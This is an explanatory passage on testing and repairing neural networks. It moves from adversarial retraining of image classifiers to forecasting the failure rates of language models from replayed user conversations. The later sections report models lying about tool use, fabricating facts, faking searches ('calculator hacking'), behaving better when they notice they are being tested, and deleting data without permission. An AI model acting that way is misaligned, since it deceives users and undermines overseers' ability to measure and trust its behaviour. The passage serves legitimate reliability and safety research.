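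Huang and colleagues also kept the training data when fine-tuning. They sampled 10,000 seeds according to latent density and searched around them for adversarial examples with five methods: HDA testing, PGD, coverage-guided testing, the filter method of Dola and colleagues, and latent search. They added 500, 5,000 or 50,000 of these examples to the training data and fine-tuned normally trained networks for ten epochs. The set of 5,000 came from 1,000 seeds and the set of 50,000 from all 10,000, with five examples per seed in both.

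This repair step does not take the operational profile into account, although the five-step procedure of 2021 had called for retraining that does. A simple way to do so is to weight the training loss:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell\bigl(f(x_i),y_i\bigr),$$

where ℓ is the loss on one picture and w is the same ratio of shares that corrected a balanced test set earlier, here applied to the retraining data. If the recycling plant's retraining data contained equally many crushed and frosted bottles, each crushed bottle would get 16 times the weight of a frosted one in summer. Huang and colleagues leave repair methods that pay more attention to the distribution to future work.

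### Scoring the repairs

Global robustness is the average of local robustness over all regions, weighted by how probable each region is:

$$R_g=\sum_{\eta}p(\eta)\,R(\eta,y).$$

Estimating local robustness in so many regions takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues used a score that is faster to compute. They generated a new adversarial example around each of the 10,000 seeds, again favouring changes that are hard to see, and measured the percentage of these examples that the repaired network classified correctly. The original network scores 0% because the examples were generated to make it fail.

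On SVHN, where the original networks classified 94.9% of ordinary test pictures correctly, the results after retraining were as follows.

| Source of tests | Score, 500 tests | Score, 5,000 | Score, 50,000 | Test accuracy, 500 tests | Test accuracy, 5,000 | Test accuracy, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDA | 51.2% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 93.9% | 88.7% | 80.6% |
| PGD | 46.4% | 72.9% | 70.1% | 93.3% | 81.4% | 63.8% |
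| Coverage-guided | 16.2% | 38.6% | 56.6% | 94.1% | 85.7% | 76.4% |
| Filter | 11.2% | 16.2% | 18.2% | 94.8% | 80.2% | 72.2% |
| Latent search | 12.2% | 20.6% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 82.3% | 78.2% |

On MNIST, where the original test accuracy was 98.7%, the scores were higher and the losses much smaller.

| Source of tests | Score, 500 tests | Score, 5,000 | Score, 50,000 | Test accuracy, 500 tests | Test accuracy, 5,000 | Test accuracy, 50,000 |
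|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDA | 89.7% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| PGD | 46.3% | 84.1% | 90.5% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Coverage-guided | 36.7% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Filter | 40.2% | 45.7% | 51.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Latent search | 37.7% | 47.3% | 55.4% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.1% |

HDA testing had the highest score in all six comparisons. It also preserved more ordinary accuracy than PGD in all six, and this advantage doesn't depend on the choice of scoring examples. This is evidence that the failures HDA finds are better retraining data than those PGD finds. Coverage-guided testing preserved more accuracy than HDA in four of the six comparisons, but its scores were far lower.

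### Why the score favours HDA testing

The scoring examples have the same small, inconspicuous changes that HDA's search produces. Retraining on HDA's tests therefore prepares a network for the kind of failure it is scored on, whereas retraining on the results of latent search mostly exposes it to larger changes. Huang and colleagues could have checked how much this matters by scoring every repaired network on adversarial examples from all five methods.

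HDA's failures may also be easy to correct. For failures generated from the same selected MNIST seeds, the average loss was 1.6 with HDA and 10.2 with PGD. These values exceed 1, so they presumably come from the network's raw class scores instead of its probabilities. A low positive loss means that the picture is just on the wrong side of the boundary between two classes, so a slight shift of the boundary corrects the classification. Huang and colleagues suggest that HDA's failures need only minor adjustments to the network, which would explain the smaller drop in accuracy.

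If a slight shift is enough, ten more epochs on the ordinary training data might correct some of the scoring examples without any new tests. On MNIST, 500 tests from even the least successful method raised the score to 36.7%. The experiment did not include networks fine-tuned without adversarial examples, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the tests.

Another problem is that the score counts failures that retraining removes but not those it adds, because all the scoring examples are failures of the original network. The repaired network may classify such an example correctly but fail on another picture in the same norm ball that the original network classified correctly. Finding these failures would require testing the repaired network with a new search.

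The retraining and scoring examples also lie around the same seeds. With 50,000 tests, every scoring example shares its norm ball with five retraining examples. But this overlap cannot explain the result with 5,000 tests, because those tests came from only a tenth of the seeds. Even if the repaired SVHN networks classified every scoring example around those seeds correctly, they needed to get at least 85% of the remaining examples right to reach 86.9%. The corrections therefore also worked on pictures that the retraining data did not include.

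The paper's statistical tests show that the differences in score are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they cannot rule out these biases. The reported spread of the scores is also surprisingly small, at 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points on MNIST, or two to six examples in 10,000. Networks trained from different random weights would normally vary more than that, so the figures may come from scoring the same networks repeatedly. Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment independently, although Huang and colleagues have published their code, data and models.

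### What happened to the failure probability

Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the training data match future use. The ordinary test pictures come from the same data sets, so under this assumption they are a fair sample of use and already contain everyday disturbances at their natural frequency. The failure probability is then the error rate on the test set. If the assumption holds, the repairs with HDA's tests made the networks less reliable. As the number of tests increased, the error rate rose from 5.1% to 6.1%, 11.3% and 19.4% on SVHN, and from 1.3% to 1.5%, 1.6% and 1.8% on MNIST.

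Huang and colleagues report these losses and expected them, because adversarial training often lowers ordinary accuracy while improving robustness. But better retraining might avoid some of the loss. After retraining on 50,000 HDA tests, the SVHN networks' accuracy fell from 96.1% to 94.4% on the training pictures and from 94.9% to 80.6% on the test pictures. The resulting gap suggests overfitting, meaning that the networks learned details of the training pictures that do not carry over to new ones. The retraining data included five nearly identical versions of each seed, which may have contributed. Networks trained adversarially from the start had no such gap, with 89.9% accuracy on the training pictures and 90.3% on the test pictures.

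The strongest argument for the repairs is that real cameras add disturbances that the test set lacks. The repaired networks would then fail more often on ordinary inputs but less often on disturbed ones, so whether they were more reliable overall would depend on how common disturbed inputs are.

### The break-even share

Huang and colleagues do not calculate this balance, but a rough calculation is possible from their figures. Let the test set stand for ordinary use, and suppose that a share p of all inputs are adversarial examples like those used for scoring. Let A be the test accuracy before the repair, A′ the test accuracy after it, and S the score. The failure probability before the repair is

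$$(1-p)(1-A)+p,$$

because the original network fails on every adversarial example of this kind. After the repair it is

$$(1-p)(1-A')+p(1-S).$$

The repair lowers the failure probability when the second expression is smaller than the first, which means that

$$p>\frac{A-A'}{(A-A')+S}.$$

With 500 HDA tests on SVHN, the accuracy loss is 1.00 percentage point and the score is 51.15%, so the break-even share is 1.00/(1.00 + 51.15), or about 1.9%.

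| Data set | HDA tests | Accuracy lost, in points | Score | Break-even share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 500 | 1.00 | 51.15% | 1.9% |
| SVHN | 5,000 | 6.19 | 86.88% | 6.7% |
| SVHN | 50,000 | 14.26 | 91.26% | 13.5% |
| MNIST | 500 | 0.21 | 89.67% | 0.2% |
| MNIST | 5,000 | 0.31 | 96.71% | 0.3% |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 0.52 | 99.12% | 0.5% |

PGD's break-even shares are higher, at 3.2%, 15.6% and 30.7% on SVHN and 2.3% with 500 tests on MNIST. Coverage-guided testing with 500 tests on MNIST has no break-even share, because it slightly raised both ordinary accuracy and the score. By this calculation, HDA's 500 tests are a better choice on MNIST only if more than about 0.8% of inputs are such adversarial examples.

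Retraining on more tests can make the model fail more often even while its score rises. If 5% of SVHN inputs were adversarial examples of this kind, retraining on 500 HDA tests would lower the failure probability from 9.9% to 8.3%, but retraining on 5,000 would raise it to 11.4%, and on 50,000 to 18.9%. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 tests raises the score by only 4.4 points and lowers accuracy by another 8.1 points, so it would reduce the failure probability only if more than about 65% of all inputs were adversarial examples.

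All these shares are probably too favourable to HDA, because they are calculated as if the score were accurate. If a repaired network fails on new pictures near the seeds, the benefit is smaller and the break-even share is higher.

### How rare the failures are

The paper's estimates of how much of a norm ball fails give a first idea of whether such shares are plausible. On SVHN, the average logarithm of the failing share was −53 for random seeds and −8.3 for the seeds that HDA testing selected, compared with the −65 and −22 already given for MNIST.

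The paper doesn't state the base of these logarithms. Its estimator comes from *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018), which used adaptive multi-level splitting to measure how often random perturbations cause failures. That algorithm adds up logarithms and stops once the estimated probability falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment the minimum is written as exp(−250), which suggests that the logarithms are natural.

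If so, the figure for the selected SVHN seeds corresponds to a failing share of about 0.026%, roughly 75 times smaller than the break-even share of 1.9%. For the selected MNIST seeds, the failing share is about ten million times smaller than the break-even share of 0.2%. Both gaps would be much larger with base-10 logarithms.

However, the average logarithm does not determine the average failing share. Suppose that 95 of 100 seeds have a failing share of 0.017% and the other five have a failing share of 50%. The average logarithm is about −8.3, as it is for the selected SVHN seeds, but the average failing share is 2.5%, which is above the break-even share. A few very vulnerable seeds can therefore make the repair worthwhile even if failures around a typical seed are extremely rare.

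Huang and colleagues also recorded failing shares too small to measure as −70, the estimator's lower limit, so an average of −65 on MNIST mainly indicates that many seeds reached that limit. Webb and colleagues similarly found that, before any robustness training, a different MNIST network was mostly robust to random perturbations within 0.1, the radius Huang and colleagues used.

An average above 1.9% is possible, since random noise caused a failure rate of 2.4% in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. But that experiment added noise to every picture. If only a tenth of the pictures in use had such noise, it would cause failures on about 0.24% of all inputs. It is also unclear whether retraining on HDA's failures would correct those that random noise causes.

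Comparing the average failing share before and after the repair, with each region weighted by its probability, would show whether reliability improved. This average is one minus global robustness as Huang and colleagues originally define it, and it can differ greatly from their score. For example, a norm ball in which 2.5 pictures in ten billion fail has a local robustness of 0.99999999975, but because a search can find one of those pictures, the ball adds nothing to the original network's score.

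Webb and colleagues acknowledge that when there is an effective attacker, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. The score may therefore be more informative about attacks than about ordinary use. Their estimator has another advantage for failures that arise by chance, because it produces a sample of failing pictures in approximately the proportions that the assumed disturbances would cause. They suggest that developers could in theory train on such samples. The retraining data around each seed would then contain mostly probable failures instead of the least visible ones.

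### Retraining on inputs from use

A more direct approach is to retrain on labelled inputs from operation and measure accuracy on later ones. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, tried this in a small experiment with MNIST. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. Measure the network's accuracy before release, then put the network into use.
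2. Let an automatic checker judge the outputs and estimate the accuracy in use without labels.
3. If the estimate is more than five percentage points below the accuracy before release, or below 80%, have people label a sample of inputs selected by DeepEST, the sampling method described earlier.
4. Add the labelled inputs to the training data, retrain the network and release it again.

The researchers trained a network on 1,000 pictures and gave it 1,000 new ones in each of eight cycles. From the fourth cycle on, they swapped the labels 2 and 7 in the operational data, and accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. The checker detected the drop, and people labelled 500 inputs in each of the next three rounds. Accuracy then rose to 73%, 78%, 89% and 89.4%, averaged over five repetitions, so the failure probability on the simulated operational data fell from 30% to under 11%. With a different checker, which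 never triggered the labelling, accuracy stayed at about 70%.

The largest improvement came when the researchers dropped the old training data and used only the 1,500 newly labelled pictures. After the swap, the old pictures of 2s and 7s had the wrong labels for the new conditions, so keeping them taught the network two contradictory rules. Hu and colleagues found that it is better to keep the original data, but this helps only when the old labels are still correct.

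The checker's success also depended on which labels the researchers swapped. It used a rule based on the three forms in which users entered digits: one for 1, 4 and 7, one for 2 and 5, and one for the remaining digits. An output of "2" from the form for 1, 4 and 7 was therefore a mistake. If the researchers had swapped 2 and 5, which share a form, this rule would have detected nothing. The other checker relied only on the training data and the network, and estimated an accuracy of 87% when it was actually 70%.

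Guerriero and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their experiment shows that retraining on operational data can greatly reduce failures after a drastic change, but it did not include networks retrained on randomly chosen inputs, so it provides no evidence that DeepEST's selection helped. Half of each cycle's inputs were labelled, so random selection might have done nearly as well.

### A fair comparison

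A fair experiment would start with recorded inputs from real use, split by time. Testers would use the earlier inputs to estimate the profile and find failures, and set aside a random sample of the later ones to measure the failure probability. Splitting by time keeps near-copies of the same scene from appearing in both sets and lets testers check whether the profile still holds a few months later.

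Every method would then repair copies of the same network with the same retraining procedure. The comparison also needs two baselines: retraining on randomly chosen operational inputs, and further training without any new tests. If HDA testing does no better than random inputs, its guidance isn't worth the extra effort, and if it does no better than further training alone, the failures it found did not contribute to the improvement.

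Methods that use the same number of tests can still need different amounts of computation and labelling. Huang and colleagues gave every method the same number of retraining examples, but HDA's search took far longer than PGD's. Operational testing needs little computation but may need a person to label every input, while HDA testing can reuse the labels of its seeds. Setting an equal budget in money would account for both computation and labelling. Each method's retraining should also be tuned with the same effort, since a poorly chosen learning rate could reduce accuracy by more than the tests improve it.

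The main result should be the change in failure probability on the later inputs. Testers can measure it quite precisely by running both versions of the network on the same n inputs. If the repair fixes b of them and breaks c, the estimated reduction in failure probability and its standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the original network fails on 500 of 10,000 inputs, and the repair fixes 150 of these but breaks 100 others. The failure probability falls by 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. If the testers had used a separate sample of 10,000 for each version, the interval would have run from about −0.1 to 1.1, so they could not have been sure that the repair helped.

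Comparing versions on the same inputs also reduces the labelling needed. Where both versions give the same output, they are either both right or both wrong, so the input doesn't affect the difference between their failure rates. People need to label only the inputs on which the outputs differ, which might be about 300 of the 10,000 in this example. To estimate each version's failure probability, testers still need a labelled sample that is random or suitably weighted.

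If labels are too scarce even for this, testers could turn to the assessment method of Zhao and colleagues. It divides the input space into small cells, multiplies each cell's probability by its failing share, and adds up the results. Because both factors are uncertain, the method also calculates the variance V of the total and gives an upper bound. For 95% confidence, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda]+1.645\sqrt{V},$$

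where λ is the failure probability. However, where a cell contains no data, the method takes the correct label from a vote among the classifier's own outputs. If the repair makes the network misclassify an entire empty cell, the new vote changes the label too, and the cell appears free of failures. For a comparison before and after a repair, testers would have to fix these labels in advance, from a source other than either network.

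Retraining depends on random choices, so repairing one network is not enough to compare methods. Researchers could train perhaps ten networks from different starting weights and use each method to repair a copy of each network. For each method, they should report the average change in reliability and how many networks became less reliable, since Pizza and Strigini showed that a method can be better on average and still miss a requirement more often.

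Finally, the researchers need to decide beforehand when to stop. They could reasonably stop when the upper bound on the failure probability meets the requirement, or when two successive rounds bring no clear improvement, and return to the last version that did improve. On SVHN, they would have continued to 50,000 tests if they had used the robustness score to decide, but would have rejected even the first 500 if they had used ordinary test accuracy.

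Testers should not reuse the same held-out sample for every such decision. If ten repairs in a row had no effect and each was checked independently with a 95% interval, there would still be about a 22% chance of at least one appearing to be an improvement. Reusing one sample also leads developers to keep whichever version happens to suit it. Testers should therefore set aside another sample and use it only once, to estimate the delivered reliability of the version intended for release.

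## Applying the procedure to language models

The developer of a popular chatbot has a continuous record of real use, which the image experiments lacked, and testers can sample from it at random. Each seed is a recorded question or conversation, and a local change is a paraphrase or an altered detail. Failures are harder to recognise than with images because many different replies can be acceptable, so a person or another model has to judge each one.

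Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a good reply once and a bad one the next time. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of failure, whereas an image either failed or didn't.

### One request in many wordings

A chatbot's profile might record how often users ask to cancel an order, but hardly how often they use each possible sentence to do so. Zhao therefore separates the request from its wording. Let P(d) be the probability of request d, K(x | d) the share of users with that request who word it as x, and p(x) the probability that the reply to x is a failure. Then

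$$\text{failure probability}=\sum_d P(d)\sum_x K(x\mid d)\,p(x).$$

The inner sum is the failure probability for one request, and it corresponds to the failing share of a norm ball.

The format or wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's output. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format of the prompts changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of the 25 rewrites. Most rewrites presumably have a much smaller effect.

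Neither experiment measured how often users choose the risky wordings. Suppose 95% of users word a request in a way that fails with probability 0.0001, and 5% in a way that fails with probability 0.02. The overall failure probability is then about 0.0011, eleven times what a tester would find with the common wording alone. If only one user in 10,000 chose the risky wording, it would add 0.000002 to the overall failure probability.

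Zhao suggests estimating these shares from users' edits and from naturally occurring differences in phrasing. He also warns that two sentences may have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text, without making the same request. Testers need even more care when they alter a detail, because changing the patient's age in a question about a medicine may also change the correct dose, just as altering an image of a 7 may turn it into a 1.

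### Replaying recorded conversations

OpenAI's researchers published an early form of testing on recorded conversations in December 2025, under the name "production evaluations". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the fuller method:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
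2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind, and use its share of the replies as the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare.

This is operational testing, so each failure counts in proportion to its frequency in the recorded traffic. The result is a failure rate per reply, which can look reassuringly low. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about 2% of conversations with 20 replies will contain a failure.

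Recorded conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. A model that notices could behave better than it would in use. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of that model's real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of its replayed conversations and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

Few other studies weight failures by real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an operational profile, but it derives the weights from the sizes of benchmark data sets because it lacks usage data. The choice of weights strongly affects the result. Zhao reports that in this work GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose requests resemble the first test 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time would get correct answers about 84% of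 the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them about 62% of the time.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in four models of the GPT-5 series. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies.

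| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Reusing the previous model's rate would have been more accurate, both for this behavior and for fabricated facts.

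The simulation's predictions were better than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but their average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was better for 8. This second comparison favours the simulation because reusing the old rate amounts to predicting no change, and nobody knows before release which rates will change.

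The other baseline was a set of difficult prompts that had previously caused failures. Where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where these prompts produced no failures and so predicted no change. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

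The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the main analysis were also made after the model's release. The researchers improved their simulation in April 2026, before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts they had registered before release did not beat the difficult prompts by a statistically significant margin.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Apart from chance, any difference between the replayed and real failure rates then had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would still have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. In this case, at least, an outdated profile caused smaller errors than an unrealistic test environment.

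Later evidence is more limited. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies will violate the harassment policy. It gives median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, but these come from replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations, so they measure the quality of the simulation, not of the forecast. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

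### Judges in place of labels

People can't read a million conversations, so another model usually judges the replies. The judge's errors, like changed labels in generated pictures, matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 replies are failures, and the judge catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 20 acceptable replies. Of the 28 flagged replies, 71% are acceptable. If a repair halves the true failure rate, the reported rate falls only from 28 to 24 per 100,000.

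OpenAI found such mistakes in its GPT-5.5 evaluations, where it traced a score for hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. Zhao notes that model judges may favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or their own answers. Using several judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may share a bias. People therefore need to check a sample of replies, including some that the judge accepted, because checking only the flagged ones cannot reveal missed failures.

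Comparing forecasts with later results doesn't expose these errors either. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so a grader that misses half of all deceptive replies would miss about half both times. The forecast could then match the measured rate even though both were half the true rate.

For some kinds of misbehaviour, the graders also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. For example, they count a claim as a fabricated fact only if the chain of thought indicates that the model did not believe it. The measurements therefore depend on how openly a model reasons. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability, or how well a monitor can infer its behaviour from such evidence, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

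### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million per use. The chance that 10,000 independent tests include it at least once is

$$1-(1-0.000001)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.01,$$

so 99 times out of 100 the testers will see nothing. In 100 million uses, however, the expected number of failures is 100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100. Replaying conversations doesn't solve this problem, and OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

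Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from prompts that have not yet caused a failure. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the p(x) of the earlier formula for one particular behaviour. Let Q(n) be the value that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is roughly the highest probability to expect among n prompts. They convert each probability into a score,

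$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If the line has slope a and intercept b, then

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi(n)+b,\qquad \psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}.$$

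The second equation in the paper has a minus sign before b that doesn't follow from the first equation. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose a tester has 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line gives Q(100) as one in a million and Q(1,000) as one in 10,000. Then −log Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. On the fitted line, it falls by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so −log Q is 6.1 for 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for 100,000. The tester would therefore forecast a failure probability of about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, more than a hundred times the value for the worst of 1,000.

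Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the settings they tried, 72% were, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

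The worst prompt is also not the whole risk, because many small probabilities can add up. The chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one reply is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Forecasts of this quantity from 1,000 prompts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words.

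Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities of harmful replies to individual prompts more directly. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives such replies more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator uses the same kind of correction. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, but it requires access to the model's weights.

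Neither method yet estimates how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. Jones and colleagues use prompts written by a model and assume that later prompts will come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues use fixed benchmark prompts and their paraphrases, and leave a realistic distribution of use to future work. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by oversampling risky conversations from the log and correcting for the bias afterwards.

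### Private logs, changing users and long tasks

Even OpenAI's researchers see only part of the operational profile. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. If people keep their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, the forecasts will miss the failures that occur there.

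Outside researchers have even less data, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Old public conversations are thus a usable but rough substitute for recent private ones.

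Users also adapt to each new model, for instance by giving harder tasks to a more capable one. A replayed conversation cannot include these tasks, and its earlier replies come from the old model. If the new model gradually draws users into harmful conversations, testing only its next reply may not reveal this. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

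These difficulties are greatest for agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a program that edits files. One task may involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulating model had access to the original task, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past responses, a model trying to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without this access, the figure was 11.6%.

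In July 2026, OpenAI used such simulations of its employees' coding tasks to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions users would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission, more often than its predecessor. Monitoring of actual internal use found increases of similar size. But some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the forecast did not rely only on use of the predecessor. A recorded task also fixes all the steps before the one under test. An agent that would have acted differently at the fifth step may never reach the situation recorded at the two-hundredth, so the frequency of that situation in old logs is weak evidence of how often the new agent will meet it.
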